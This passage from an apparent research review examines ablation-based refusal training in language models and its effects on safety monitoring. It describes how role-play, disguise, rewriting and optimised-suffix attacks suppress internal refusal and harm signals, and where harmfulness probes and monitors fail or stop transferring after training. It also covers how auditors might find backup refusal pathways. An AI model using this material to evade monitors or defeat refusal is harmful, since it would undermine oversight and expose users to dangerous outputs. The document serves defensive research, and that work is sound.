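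Real prompt attacks look more like the first kind. In the fail-closed Llama3-8B, they reduced activation along the first five directions by 10% to 58%, but did not eliminate it along any of them. Coalson and Hong take the remaining activation to confirm that the model is fail-closed, but a model with one strong pathway could also survive the same attacks.

Some attacks act before refusal begins. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. A role-play attack suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Automated rewriting suppressed the harmfulness signal, and a code disguise suppressed both. Extra refusal pathways should help against the role-play attack, but they would do little against the other two if every pathway relied on the harmfulness signal.

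The harmfulness signal often returned while the model was writing its answer, too late to stop it. Chua and colleagues therefore trained models to activate harmfulness and refusal together, both when reading the request and when answering. This lowered average attack success by a factor of about 4.7 in two models. The training used no ablation, and the trained models over-refused less than the originals. Connecting refusal to a later check for harm is therefore another way to make models more robust without duplicate refusal pathways.

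A more direct test would be to disable the backups in a fail-closed model, leave its main refusal pathway intact, and repeat the prompt attacks. If the protection comes from redundancy, the attacks should succeed more often.

### Further fine-tuning and reasoning models

Anyone who can download a model's weights can also fine-tune it to comply with harmful requests. Xie and colleagues treat this threat as out of scope. Brugere and colleagues also left it out of their 2026 benchmark, for which they retrained ReFAT and five other published defences on eight models.

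*Fool's Gold* (2026) cites a benchmark of attacks on open models in which fine-tuning was the main threat and existing defences became less effective when the attack varied. Redundancy may not help much against fine-tuning, which can weaken every active refusal pathway at once or change the later layers that respond to those pathways.

Coalson and Hong also did not test reasoning models, and they warn that these models may refuse through nonlinear mechanisms that the method does not target. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) argues that a chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal. If so, removing one direction during training may leave much of a reasoning model's refusal mechanism intact, which would put less pressure on the model to develop another.

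## Can a probe still read the safety signal after the training?

A newly trained probe can still read the safety signal. In the one study that tested this, probes fitted to ReFAT-trained models distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with about 99% accuracy, the same as in the original model. It is less certain that a probe fitted before the training would still work afterward, or that any probe could read the refusal mechanisms added last. The answer depends largely on whether the probe is meant to detect a harmful request, an upcoming refusal, or the particular mechanism producing the refusal.

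### Harmfulness and refusal are separate signals

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the first two signals at different token positions, one at the last token of the user's instruction and the other at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that follows the instruction.

The most informative prompts were those the model got wrong, either by accepting a harmful instruction or by refusing a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues found that when the model accepted a harmful instruction, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful instructions, but its activations at the end of the prompt resembled those for harmless instructions it accepted. A probe at the end of the instruction therefore reads mostly harmfulness, and a probe at the end of the prompt reads mostly refusal.

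Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless instruction can make the model refuse, so refusals alone don't distinguish the two. The researchers therefore asked the model whether an instruction could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". For an instruction to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful instruction, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction thus seems to promote negative replies whether or not the request is harmful.

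Zhao and colleagues reported a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Removing the refusal direction would therefore leave √(1 − 0.1²), or 99.5%, of the harmfulness direction's length. If other models are similar, old and new refusal pathways could easily share a harm detector, which would make monitoring easier.

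Disguising a harmful request can weaken both the refusal signal and the harm signal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, separated refusal features from features for particular kinds of harm. They compared plainly worded requests that the models refused with disguised versions that the models answered. The disguise reduced refusal features by 73% in Gemma-2-2B and 40% in Llama-3.1-8B. It reduced harm features less, by 49% in Gemma and 10% in Llama.

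Zhao and colleagues used that difference to build Latent Guard, a monitor that classifies requests by the model's internal harmfulness signal. On requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

### What developers' probes look for

Google DeepMind uses probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a system that clears requests with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and has a language model judge the rest. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model produced a lower error rate than using the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

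Probes trained on short requests worked poorly on long ones until researchers changed the probes' design. Even the improved probes did not substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

These probes are meant to detect harmful requests, not refusals, so an extra refusal pathway would not necessarily affect them. But they read the activations of a particular model, and any fine-tuning can change those activations.

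### Newly trained probes stay accurate

Merchan and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe at the input to every layer of each Llama-3.2-1B model they trained. They trained the probes on the last token of up to 1,000 prompts and tested them on 1,000 others, half of them harmful. The best probe in each of the 13 versions of the model, including the original, was between 98.8% and 99.3% accurate.

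The table compares four versions. Its third column shows how accurately someone could classify the prompts by knowing only whether the model refused them.

| Model | Refuses harmless prompts | Accuracy from refusals alone | Best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 7.8% | 95.2% | 99.2% |
| ReFAT, one epoch | 23.8% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| ReFAT, three epochs | 21.2% | 89.4% | 99.2% |
| Mean and covariance matching, no distillation | 52.8% | 70.1% | 98.8% |

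The one-epoch ReFAT model refused all the harmful prompts and answered 76.2% of the harmless ones, so classifying prompts by whether it refused them would be correct (100 + 76.2)/2 = 88.1% of the time. The probe did much better, so it must read more than the decision to refuse. The last model is stronger evidence of this, because it refused more than half of the harmless prompts while a probe could still identify almost all of them as harmless.

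This is the main evidence against the worry about monitoring. After ReFAT, probe accuracy at every layer stayed within 0.9 percentage points of the original model's. A small nonlinear probe did no better than the linear one, so there was no sign of a harm signal that only a nonlinear probe could read. Merchan and colleagues point out that a model must retain information about harmfulness to refuse selectively. Successful safety training should therefore leave something for a probe to find.

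### What 99% accuracy leaves open

The test used only harmful prompts that the original model had refused and harmless prompts that it had answered. This excludes disguised harmful requests that the original model had answered, which are among the requests an operator most needs to detect. The results don't show whether the probes would catch them.

A probe can also succeed by using superficial differences between datasets. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found that the prompts in one common harmful set all ended with a full stop, while those in a common harmless set usually did not. Punctuation alone separated the sets almost perfectly until Llorente-Saguer removed it. Merchan and colleagues drew their harmful and harmless prompts from one collection, which reduces this risk, but the two kinds can still differ in topic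 and vocabulary.

A probe trained on only a few kinds of harm may also miss others. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* similarly found that the directions for different kinds of harm did not converge to one direction during Olmo 3 7B's training.

A probe can also be accurate on a balanced test yet raise many false alarms in use. Across 12 small models, Llorente-Saguer's best linear method had an average AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless prompts, the method caught 79.7% of harmful ones. A simpler method with an AUROC of 0.975 caught 70.6%.

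At those rates, if 100 of 100,000 requests were harmful, the better method would catch about 80 of them and raise 999 false alarms. Merchan and colleagues do not report detection at a fixed false-alarm rate, so we can't tell from their 99% how useful the probes would be when harmful requests are rare.

Finally, they trained new probes for each model, so the results show that the information is still present, but not that an operator could keep using an old probe.

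### Would an old probe still work?

No published study appears to have measured the accuracy of a probe fitted before ablation-based training and used unchanged afterwards. In the closest test, Llorente-Saguer found harmfulness directions in base models and applied them to the chat versions of the same models. The table shows the share of harmful prompts caught with the false alarm rate limited to 1%.

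| Model family | Angle between the base and chat directions | Caught with the base model's direction | Caught with the chat model's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 81.5% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 59.7% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 17.5% | 75.1% |

The direction fitted before the training worked almost as well as a new one in three model families but failed in Gemma-3. Gemma-3 still had a harm signal, since a newly fitted direction caught 75.1% of harmful prompts, but the signal's direction had changed. The old direction still had an AUROC of 0.922, so that metric alone would have made the failure look mild.

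Removing refusal from the chat models did much less damage. A direction fitted to the chat version lost at most 0.003 AUROC when Llorente-Saguer applied it to a version with the refusal direction edited out of its weights. This fits the finding that harmfulness and refusal are mostly separate, but deleting a direction differs from training a model to work without it.

In their work on fail-closed alignment, Coalson and Hong found direction 1 in Llama3-8B before they fine-tuned it. In the trained model, this direction was still at least twice as active on harmful prompts as on ordinary harmless ones. This shows that at least one old direction kept a useful signal, though it does not give an error rate.

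This fits the gradient argument, since removing a direction during training does not penalise the old signal. By contrast, rewarding a model for a low probe score directly favours activations that hide the signal from the probe.

An operator could settle the question with little effort by saving the old probe and its alarm threshold, applying both to the trained model, and comparing the results with those of a new probe. The comparison should include attack prompts, because the old and new probes might agree on plain requests but not on disguised ones.

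### The five directions near zero

The main evidence for the worry comes from the other directions in the fail-closed Llama3-8B. Coalson and Hong measured the cosine similarity between each direction and the model's activations, averaged over all layers. Directions 1 to 5 averaged 0.07 to 0.08 on harmful prompts, while none of the ten directions averaged more than 0.03 on 200 harmless prompts.

Activation along directions 6 to 10 stayed near zero on every kind of prompt, so Coalson and Hong suspect nonlinear mechanisms. A monitor that read only the average activation along these directions would have almost no signal, even if the mechanisms learned in the corresponding training rounds could produce refusals.

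The measurements could have less worrying explanations. Before measuring each direction, the researchers removed the part it shared with earlier ones. If direction 6 were mostly a mixture of the first five, they would have measured only the small part that was new. A reading near zero could then mean that the search had found little new, rather than a silent mechanism.

Averaging over layers can hide a signal too. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so a direction with a reading of 0.08 in two of them and zero in the rest would average only 0.005. A probe at either of those two layers could still detect it.

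Coalson and Hong also report that eight of the ten directions were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Directions 1 to 5 account for at most five of those eight, so at least three come from the group near zero. The two findings are compatible because a difference can be statistically reliable but too small to help a monitor.

Suppose readings along a direction are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01 for both harmful and harmless prompts, and researchers test 200 of each. The standard error of the difference in means is 0.01 × √(2/200) = 0.001. A difference of 0.003 would be highly significant, but a random harmful prompt would score higher than a random harmless one only 58% of the time. With a difference of 0.04, close to the smallest gap for directions 1 to 5, it would score higher more than 99% of the time.

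The near-zero readings support the worry that an operator could still detect harmful requests through directions 1 to 5 but not see whether the mechanisms from later rounds still work. Training a probe on each layer's full activations in a fail-closed model would show whether the later rounds hid anything else, but Coalson and Hong do not report such a test.

### Monitoring several directions at once

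Redundancy across the first five directions could help a monitor, because some attacks suppress directions 3 to 5 less than directions 1 and 2. Coalson and Hong found that two attacks, one that evolves a disguise for the request and one that has a model rewrite it, cut activation by 53% to 58% along directions 1 and 2 and by 25% to 45% along directions 3 to 5. An optimised suffix cut activation along all five by 10% to 15%.

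Suppose a plain harmful request gives a reading of 0.075 on each of the five directions, and an attack lowers the first two readings by 55% and the other three by 35%. The table compares three monitors, using 0.03 as the harmless level.

| | Direction 1 only | Direction 3 only | Average of directions 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Same request under attack | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
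| Margin above the harmless level | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.013 |

A monitor that read only direction 1 would lose almost all its margin. Direction 3 would do better here, but the operator may not know in advance which direction an attack will affect least. Averaging the five directions avoids that guess and keeps a margin of 0.013. It also reduces random variation in the readings, provided the directions do not all vary together.

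Raising an alarm when any one direction is high would be more sensitive, but it could produce more false alarms. If each direction flagged 1% of harmless requests, and these errors were independent, the five together would flag 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The operator would have to raise the thresholds to reduce false alarms, and would lose some of the extra sensitivity.

The example probably makes monitoring look easier than it would be. The harmless level is an average over ordinary prompts, so some harmless requests will score above 0.03, especially if they resemble dangerous ones. The reductions are also averages over all attack attempts, and the fail-closed Llama3-8B gave harmful answers to only about 0.5% of them. The few attacks that succeeded may have suppressed the directions much more than the average.

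### Probes that read only refusal features

A probe tied closely to the original refusal mechanism is most at risk of failing if that mechanism changes. Yeo and colleagues trained one such probe on 7 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B and another on 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. They compared these sparse probes with dense probes, which read the whole activation. They trained all the probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on new plainly worded harmful prompts and on disguised harmful prompts that the models had answered.

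| Model | Probe | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Disguised harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | dense | 85% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-2B | sparse | 88% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | dense | 97% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | sparse | 83% | 34% |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that the sparse probes generalise better. They reach this conclusion by counting "harmless" as the correct label for the disguised prompts, because the model had not refused them. This label makes sense for predicting refusal, but an operator looking for harmful requests would want the probe to flag those prompts, and the sparse probes were worse at this in both models.

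The dense probe's 97% in Llama also doesn't show that it can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, because a probe that flags nearly everything would get the same result. A random baseline in the same study flagged 99% of both kinds of harmful prompt, and the comparison gives no false-alarm rates on harmless prompts.

Yeo and colleagues chose the sparse features from those closest to the original refusal direction. If ablation-based training made a model refuse through other features, the old sparse probe could read low while the model still refused. The researchers did not test their probes on a model trained this way. To keep predicting refusals, an operator would probably have to search for the relevant features again after the training.

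## Does testing parts one at a time miss the backups, and can they be found?

Testing parts one at a time can miss backups. If either of two pathways is enough to make a model refuse, the model still refuses when only one is removed, so both look unimportant. Removing a known part before testing the others can reveal many backups. However, nobody seems to have published such a search for backup heads or neurons in a model trained with ablation.

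The name-mover circuit in GPT-2 small shows the problem in a real model. Gong and colleagues found that removing either the three name movers or the eight known backups lowers the margin for the right name by only about 0.3 logits, while removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30. Removing heads one at a time revealed even less. When they set the name movers aside and ranked the other 141 heads by the effect of removing each, none of the eight backups reached the top 20.

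The result of testing parts one at a time also depends on which kind of part is removed. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reported that removing any single attention head from Qwen2.5-1.5B leaves refusal intact. But *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports that a model of the same family and size failed to refuse 99.8% of harmful requests after one direction was removed. An audit needed only 120 queries to certify the direction's effect at a threshold of 0.9. Testing one direction at a time is therefore quick and reliable in a model that depends on one direction, even when testing one head at a time finds nothing, but ablation-based training is meant to remove that dependence.

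### Restoring parts and testing combinations

One remedy is to disable all the suspected pathways and restore them one at a time. In the redundant toy model from the first section, restoring either pathway brings the total back to 3, so the model refuses and the test detects both pathways. But when two pathways contribute 1.2 each and the model needs 2 to refuse, restoring either one is not enough. Restoration misses these pathways even though removing either one would reveal it, so an auditor needs both tests. Gong and colleagues cite work by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) that combines the two for this reason. Restoration also requires a list of suspected pathways, because disabling everything would leave no working model to restore a part to.

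Without a list, the auditor could try every combination, but the number grows quickly. Gong and colleagues took about 180 seconds on one graphics processor to remove each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B once, using 48 prompts. The table shows how long larger combinations would take at that speed.

| Heads removed together | Number of tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 523,776 | 26 hours |
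| 3 | about 178 million | about a year |

Even testing parts three at a time may not be enough. In GPT-2 small, the three name movers and their eight known backups total eleven heads, and the model's 144 heads can form about 9 quadrillion sets of that size.

### Removing a known set first

Gong and colleagues avoid most of these combinations with a method they call conditional co-ablation. The auditor supplies a primary set *S* of parts already known to matter. The method then removes every other part *u* twice, once from the intact model and once from the model without *S*, and scores how much the effect grows:

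score(*u*) = *E*(effect of removing *u* after *S*) − *E*(effect of removing *u* alone)

Each effect is a list of logit changes, one for each possible next token. *E* is the variance of these changes, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over prompts. If every logit shifts by the same amount, the variance is zero, as it should be, because the probabilities don't change.

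Suppose the intact model gives each of two possible next tokens a probability of 50%. Removing a head alone lowers the first token's logit by 0.2, which gives a variance of 0.01. Removing it after removing *S* lowers that logit by 2, which gives a variance of 1. The head's score is 0.99. A head that lowered the logit by 2 both times would score 0, because removing it had the same effect when *S* was intact.

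Their first proposition shows why the second measurement can be essential. The proof compares a backup *b* with an irrelevant part *n*, both of which have an activation of 1. Let *q* be 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its removal. The strength of the model's answer is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*

and *n* does not appear in the formula at all.

| | *b* and *n* present | *b* removed | *n* removed |
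|---|---|---|---|
| Primary set working | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Primary set removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*b* and *n* differ only in the second row. In the first row, they have the same activation, and removing either one has no effect. Small changes to them have no effect either, so a gradient-based score would also rate them equally.

The second proposition relates the growth in a candidate's effect to its interactions with the primary set. Two parts interact when removing both does more or less damage than the two separate removals added together. In the table, removing the primary set alone does no damage, removing *b* alone does none, and removing both does 1 unit of damage, so all the damage comes from their interaction. If the primary set has three parts, a candidate could interact with any one of them, any two or all three, for seven possible interactions. Gong and colleagues prove that the change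 in the candidate's effect equals the sum of all seven. The auditor gets this sum without testing each combination, although interactions in opposite directions can cancel out.

The method needs about two tests per candidate. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, that took six minutes.

### How well the search works

Gong and colleagues could check their results against known backups only in GPT-2 small. Given the three name movers, their method recovered the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941. The best standard importance score computed from the intact model alone reached 0.665. On average, about 8 of the 133 other heads ranked above a backup under their method, compared with about 45 under the standard score.

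The ranking can shortlist backups but not pick them out reliably. Its top eight included four of the eight backups, and its top 20 included six. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them put all eight in the top 20. Gong and colleagues still prefer subtraction because their second proposition applies to it directly and division becomes unstable when the first effect is close to zero.

They also tested whether adding the heads they found makes the known circuit more complete. They kept one set of heads active, replaced the outputs of the rest with averages, and measured how much the margin fell when they removed the name movers. In a complete circuit, the margin should fall as much as it does in the full model. The difference between the two drops, which they call incompleteness, was 0.47 for the circuit without backups. It was 0.24 after they added their top eight heads and 0.50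 after they added eight random heads instead.

A low incompleteness score doesn't prove that the search found the right heads. Heads ranked only by their effect after the removal lowered incompleteness further, to 0.18, although they included just one known backup. Better evidence comes from removing the name movers and holding the top eight heads at their original outputs, so that those eight could not respond. The margin then fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups, so the known list may leave out some heads that help the model recover.

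Outside GPT-2 small, the evidence that conditional co-ablation is necessary is weak. In eight other models, the researchers removed the four main induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, and compared methods for choosing ten more heads to remove. Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random heads in all eight models, with an average of 6.7 times as much. But removing heads chosen by a score computed from the intact model did an average of 6.9 times as much damage as removing random heads. Induction may be a poor test because there may have been few dormant backups to find. Rushing and Nanda saw little compensation when they removed induction heads.

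### What if the auditor starts with the wrong set?

Conditional co-ablation must be given the primary set, and its results depend heavily on that set being right. Gong and colleagues generated 5,000 random sets of three heads and picked the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall effect on the output. Starting from these wrong sets, the method recovered the backups with an average AUROC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

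A partial list is much less of a problem. One correct name mover was enough to reach a score of 0.94. Adding unrelated heads to the full set lowered the score gradually, from 0.92 with one to 0.74 with four. An auditor who is sure of only one part may therefore do better starting with that part alone than adding guesses.

The method can also fail with the right set if the backups have their own backups. Suppose A normally makes the model refuse, B takes over when A fails, and C takes over when both fail. The table shows what each would contribute if refusal required a total of 2.

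| Removed | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A | removed | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | removed | 0 | 3 |
| A and B | removed | removed | 3 | 3 |
| A, B and C | removed | removed | removed | 0 |

Removing B doesn't change the total either before or after A is lost, so B scores 0 even though it is a perfect backup. This could easily happen after several rounds of fail-closed alignment.

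However, B's own contribution rises from 0 to 3 when A fails, so the auditor could find B by measuring contributions instead of damage. B would then join the primary set, and the next search would find C. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution to the right name recovered the known backups slightly better than conditional co-ablation, with an AUROC of 0.971. Wang and colleagues originally identified those backups in much the same way, so the comparison favours this measure. The measure also captures only what a part writes directly to the output, so it could miss a backup that acts through later layers.

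### Signs of a backup in the intact model

The first proposition describes a completely dormant backup, but real backups may be detectable before the primary set is removed. One in GPT-2 small contributed 0.07 to the right name's lead in the intact model and 0.21 after the name movers were removed. Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter, and the average effect of removing a backup rose almost evenly from 0.047 to 0.104. An auditor might therefore detect such backups by weakening the primary set slightly, which disturbs the model less than removing it.

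Other signs of backups require no ablation. Ranking heads by how closely their activity correlated with that of the name movers gave an AUROC of 0.93, and ranking them by how strongly they attended to the right name gave 0.96. These results are consistent with the proposition, which covers only scores based on a part's own activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. The first ranking also uses the name movers' activity, and the second uses knowledge of what name movers do.

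But parts that are active together don't necessarily do the same job. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with eight heads chosen by each method, then compared the resulting margin with the margin after removing the known backups. The average difference was 1.79 for the heads most active alongside the name movers, 1.24 for random heads and 0.99 for the heads found by conditional co-ablation.

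Ahmad and colleagues found signs of compensation in the weights. For 81 components, they measured how closely the weights that read the residual stream align with what the core truth neuron writes to it. Components with more closely aligned weights tended to respond more strongly when the researchers disturbed the neuron, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean identical rankings). The alignment doesn't show whether a component supports or opposes the core. It also correlated about as strongly with the components' effects in the intact model, so it may partly identify components that are influential in general.

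All these signs work best for backups that resemble the primary parts or receive signals from them. Ablation-based training may produce backups that do neither. While the old refusal direction is absent, training cannot train later layers to use it, so a new pathway may have no connection to the old one. If the new pathway also detects harm in a different way, the two may not be active on the same prompts. An auditor looking for similarities would then find little.

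### Does random removal make features harder to interpret?

Training with random removal could also make the individual parts harder to understand. The closest evidence comes from studies of dropout. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) found that in networks trained with more dropout, a few axes accounted for more of the variation in activations. Many neurons were therefore repeating one another's information. The paper compares this redundancy to an error-correcting code. A simple code of this kind sends each digit three times, so the receiver can recover the message after losing one copy.

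The drawback is that a network with a limited number of neurons has to reuse them for different features. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) summarises the finding as a trade-off: spreading features across neurons protects against damage but makes neurons with a single meaning less likely. Neurons with several unrelated meanings are called polysemantic. If a neuron responds to both threats of violence and cooking instructions, for example, an auditor can't tell from its activity alone which one the model has detected.

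Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured how many features a network can hold under dropout. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features and calculated each feature's share *p*ᵢ of the total activity. The effective number of features is

*F* = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activity give *F* = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, *F* falls to about 2.6.

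Bereska and colleagues trained small networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons to tell whether the number of 1s in a short string of bits was odd or even. Dropout reduced *F* by up to half, and the narrowest networks lost the most. The researchers suggest that storing each feature in several neurons uses up capacity, so the network drops the less important features. But accuracy also fell, so the networks may have failed to learn some of the missing features. The researchers call the finding preliminary.

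The effect on auditing depends on the auditor's tools. Spreading a feature over many neurons makes the neurons harder to study one by one. But the feature could become easier to find as a direction, because there are fewer features overall and the neurons repeat one another. Huang and colleagues' attention head dropout might have the same mixed effect, making each head less informative while leaving a clear refusal direction that many heads share.

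Dropout may also affect how well an auditor can see what a part does. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) compares two versions of Pythia-160M, one trained with dropout and one without. The version with dropout had roughly ten directions in its residual stream with much less influence on the logits than the others. Neurons that write there can still change the model's confidence through LayerNorm, but an auditor who measured only what they add directly to the logits could miss them. The paper's explanation, still a hypothesis, is that dropout causes this by rewarding redundant storage.

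None of these studies looked at refusal. They also used dropout throughout training, whereas ablation-based safety training is a short fine-tuning run on a model that has already learned its features, so it may rearrange far less of the network.

### Using the training record

Fail-closed alignment keeps a list of every direction it removes, so an auditor can use that list as the primary set instead of guessing one. DeepRefusal leaves one direction, ReFAT leaves only the latest ones, and attention head dropout leaves none. A developer could easily save ReFAT's directions during training, although many might be near-copies.

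However, what the model learns in one round can be added to the list only in the next, so the list includes nothing learned in the tenth round. This fits Coalson and Hong's finding that Llama3-8B still refuses after losing all ten directions. If the developer keeps the model from an earlier round, the list may leave out less, because the next direction on it comes from a search of that model.

Running the search again after training would close the gap only for mechanisms that a search for linear directions can find. To help find the rest, an auditor could take the models saved after two successive rounds, remove the same directions from both, and look for heads or MLPs that contribute more to refusal in the later one. An outside auditor would need the developer to release both the list and the saved models.

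No published study appears to have used conditional co-ablation, or a similar search for backup heads and neurons, on a model with ablation-based training. Coalson and Hong did not run such a search, and they say they cannot fully explain why their method works. Merchan and colleagues came closest by repeatedly searching for refusal directions in small ReFAT models, but they did not identify the heads or MLPs that produced those directions.

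The fail-closed Llama3-8B would be a good first case. An auditor could remove each head and MLP, first with the ten listed directions intact and then with them removed, and record the damage to refusal and the change in every other part's contribution. The parts that became more important would be the candidate backups. Removing them together with the ten directions should end refusal while leaving ordinary answers coherent, and removing the same number of random parts instead should not end refusal. If refusal survived removal of the candidates, the auditor could add them to the primary set and search again.
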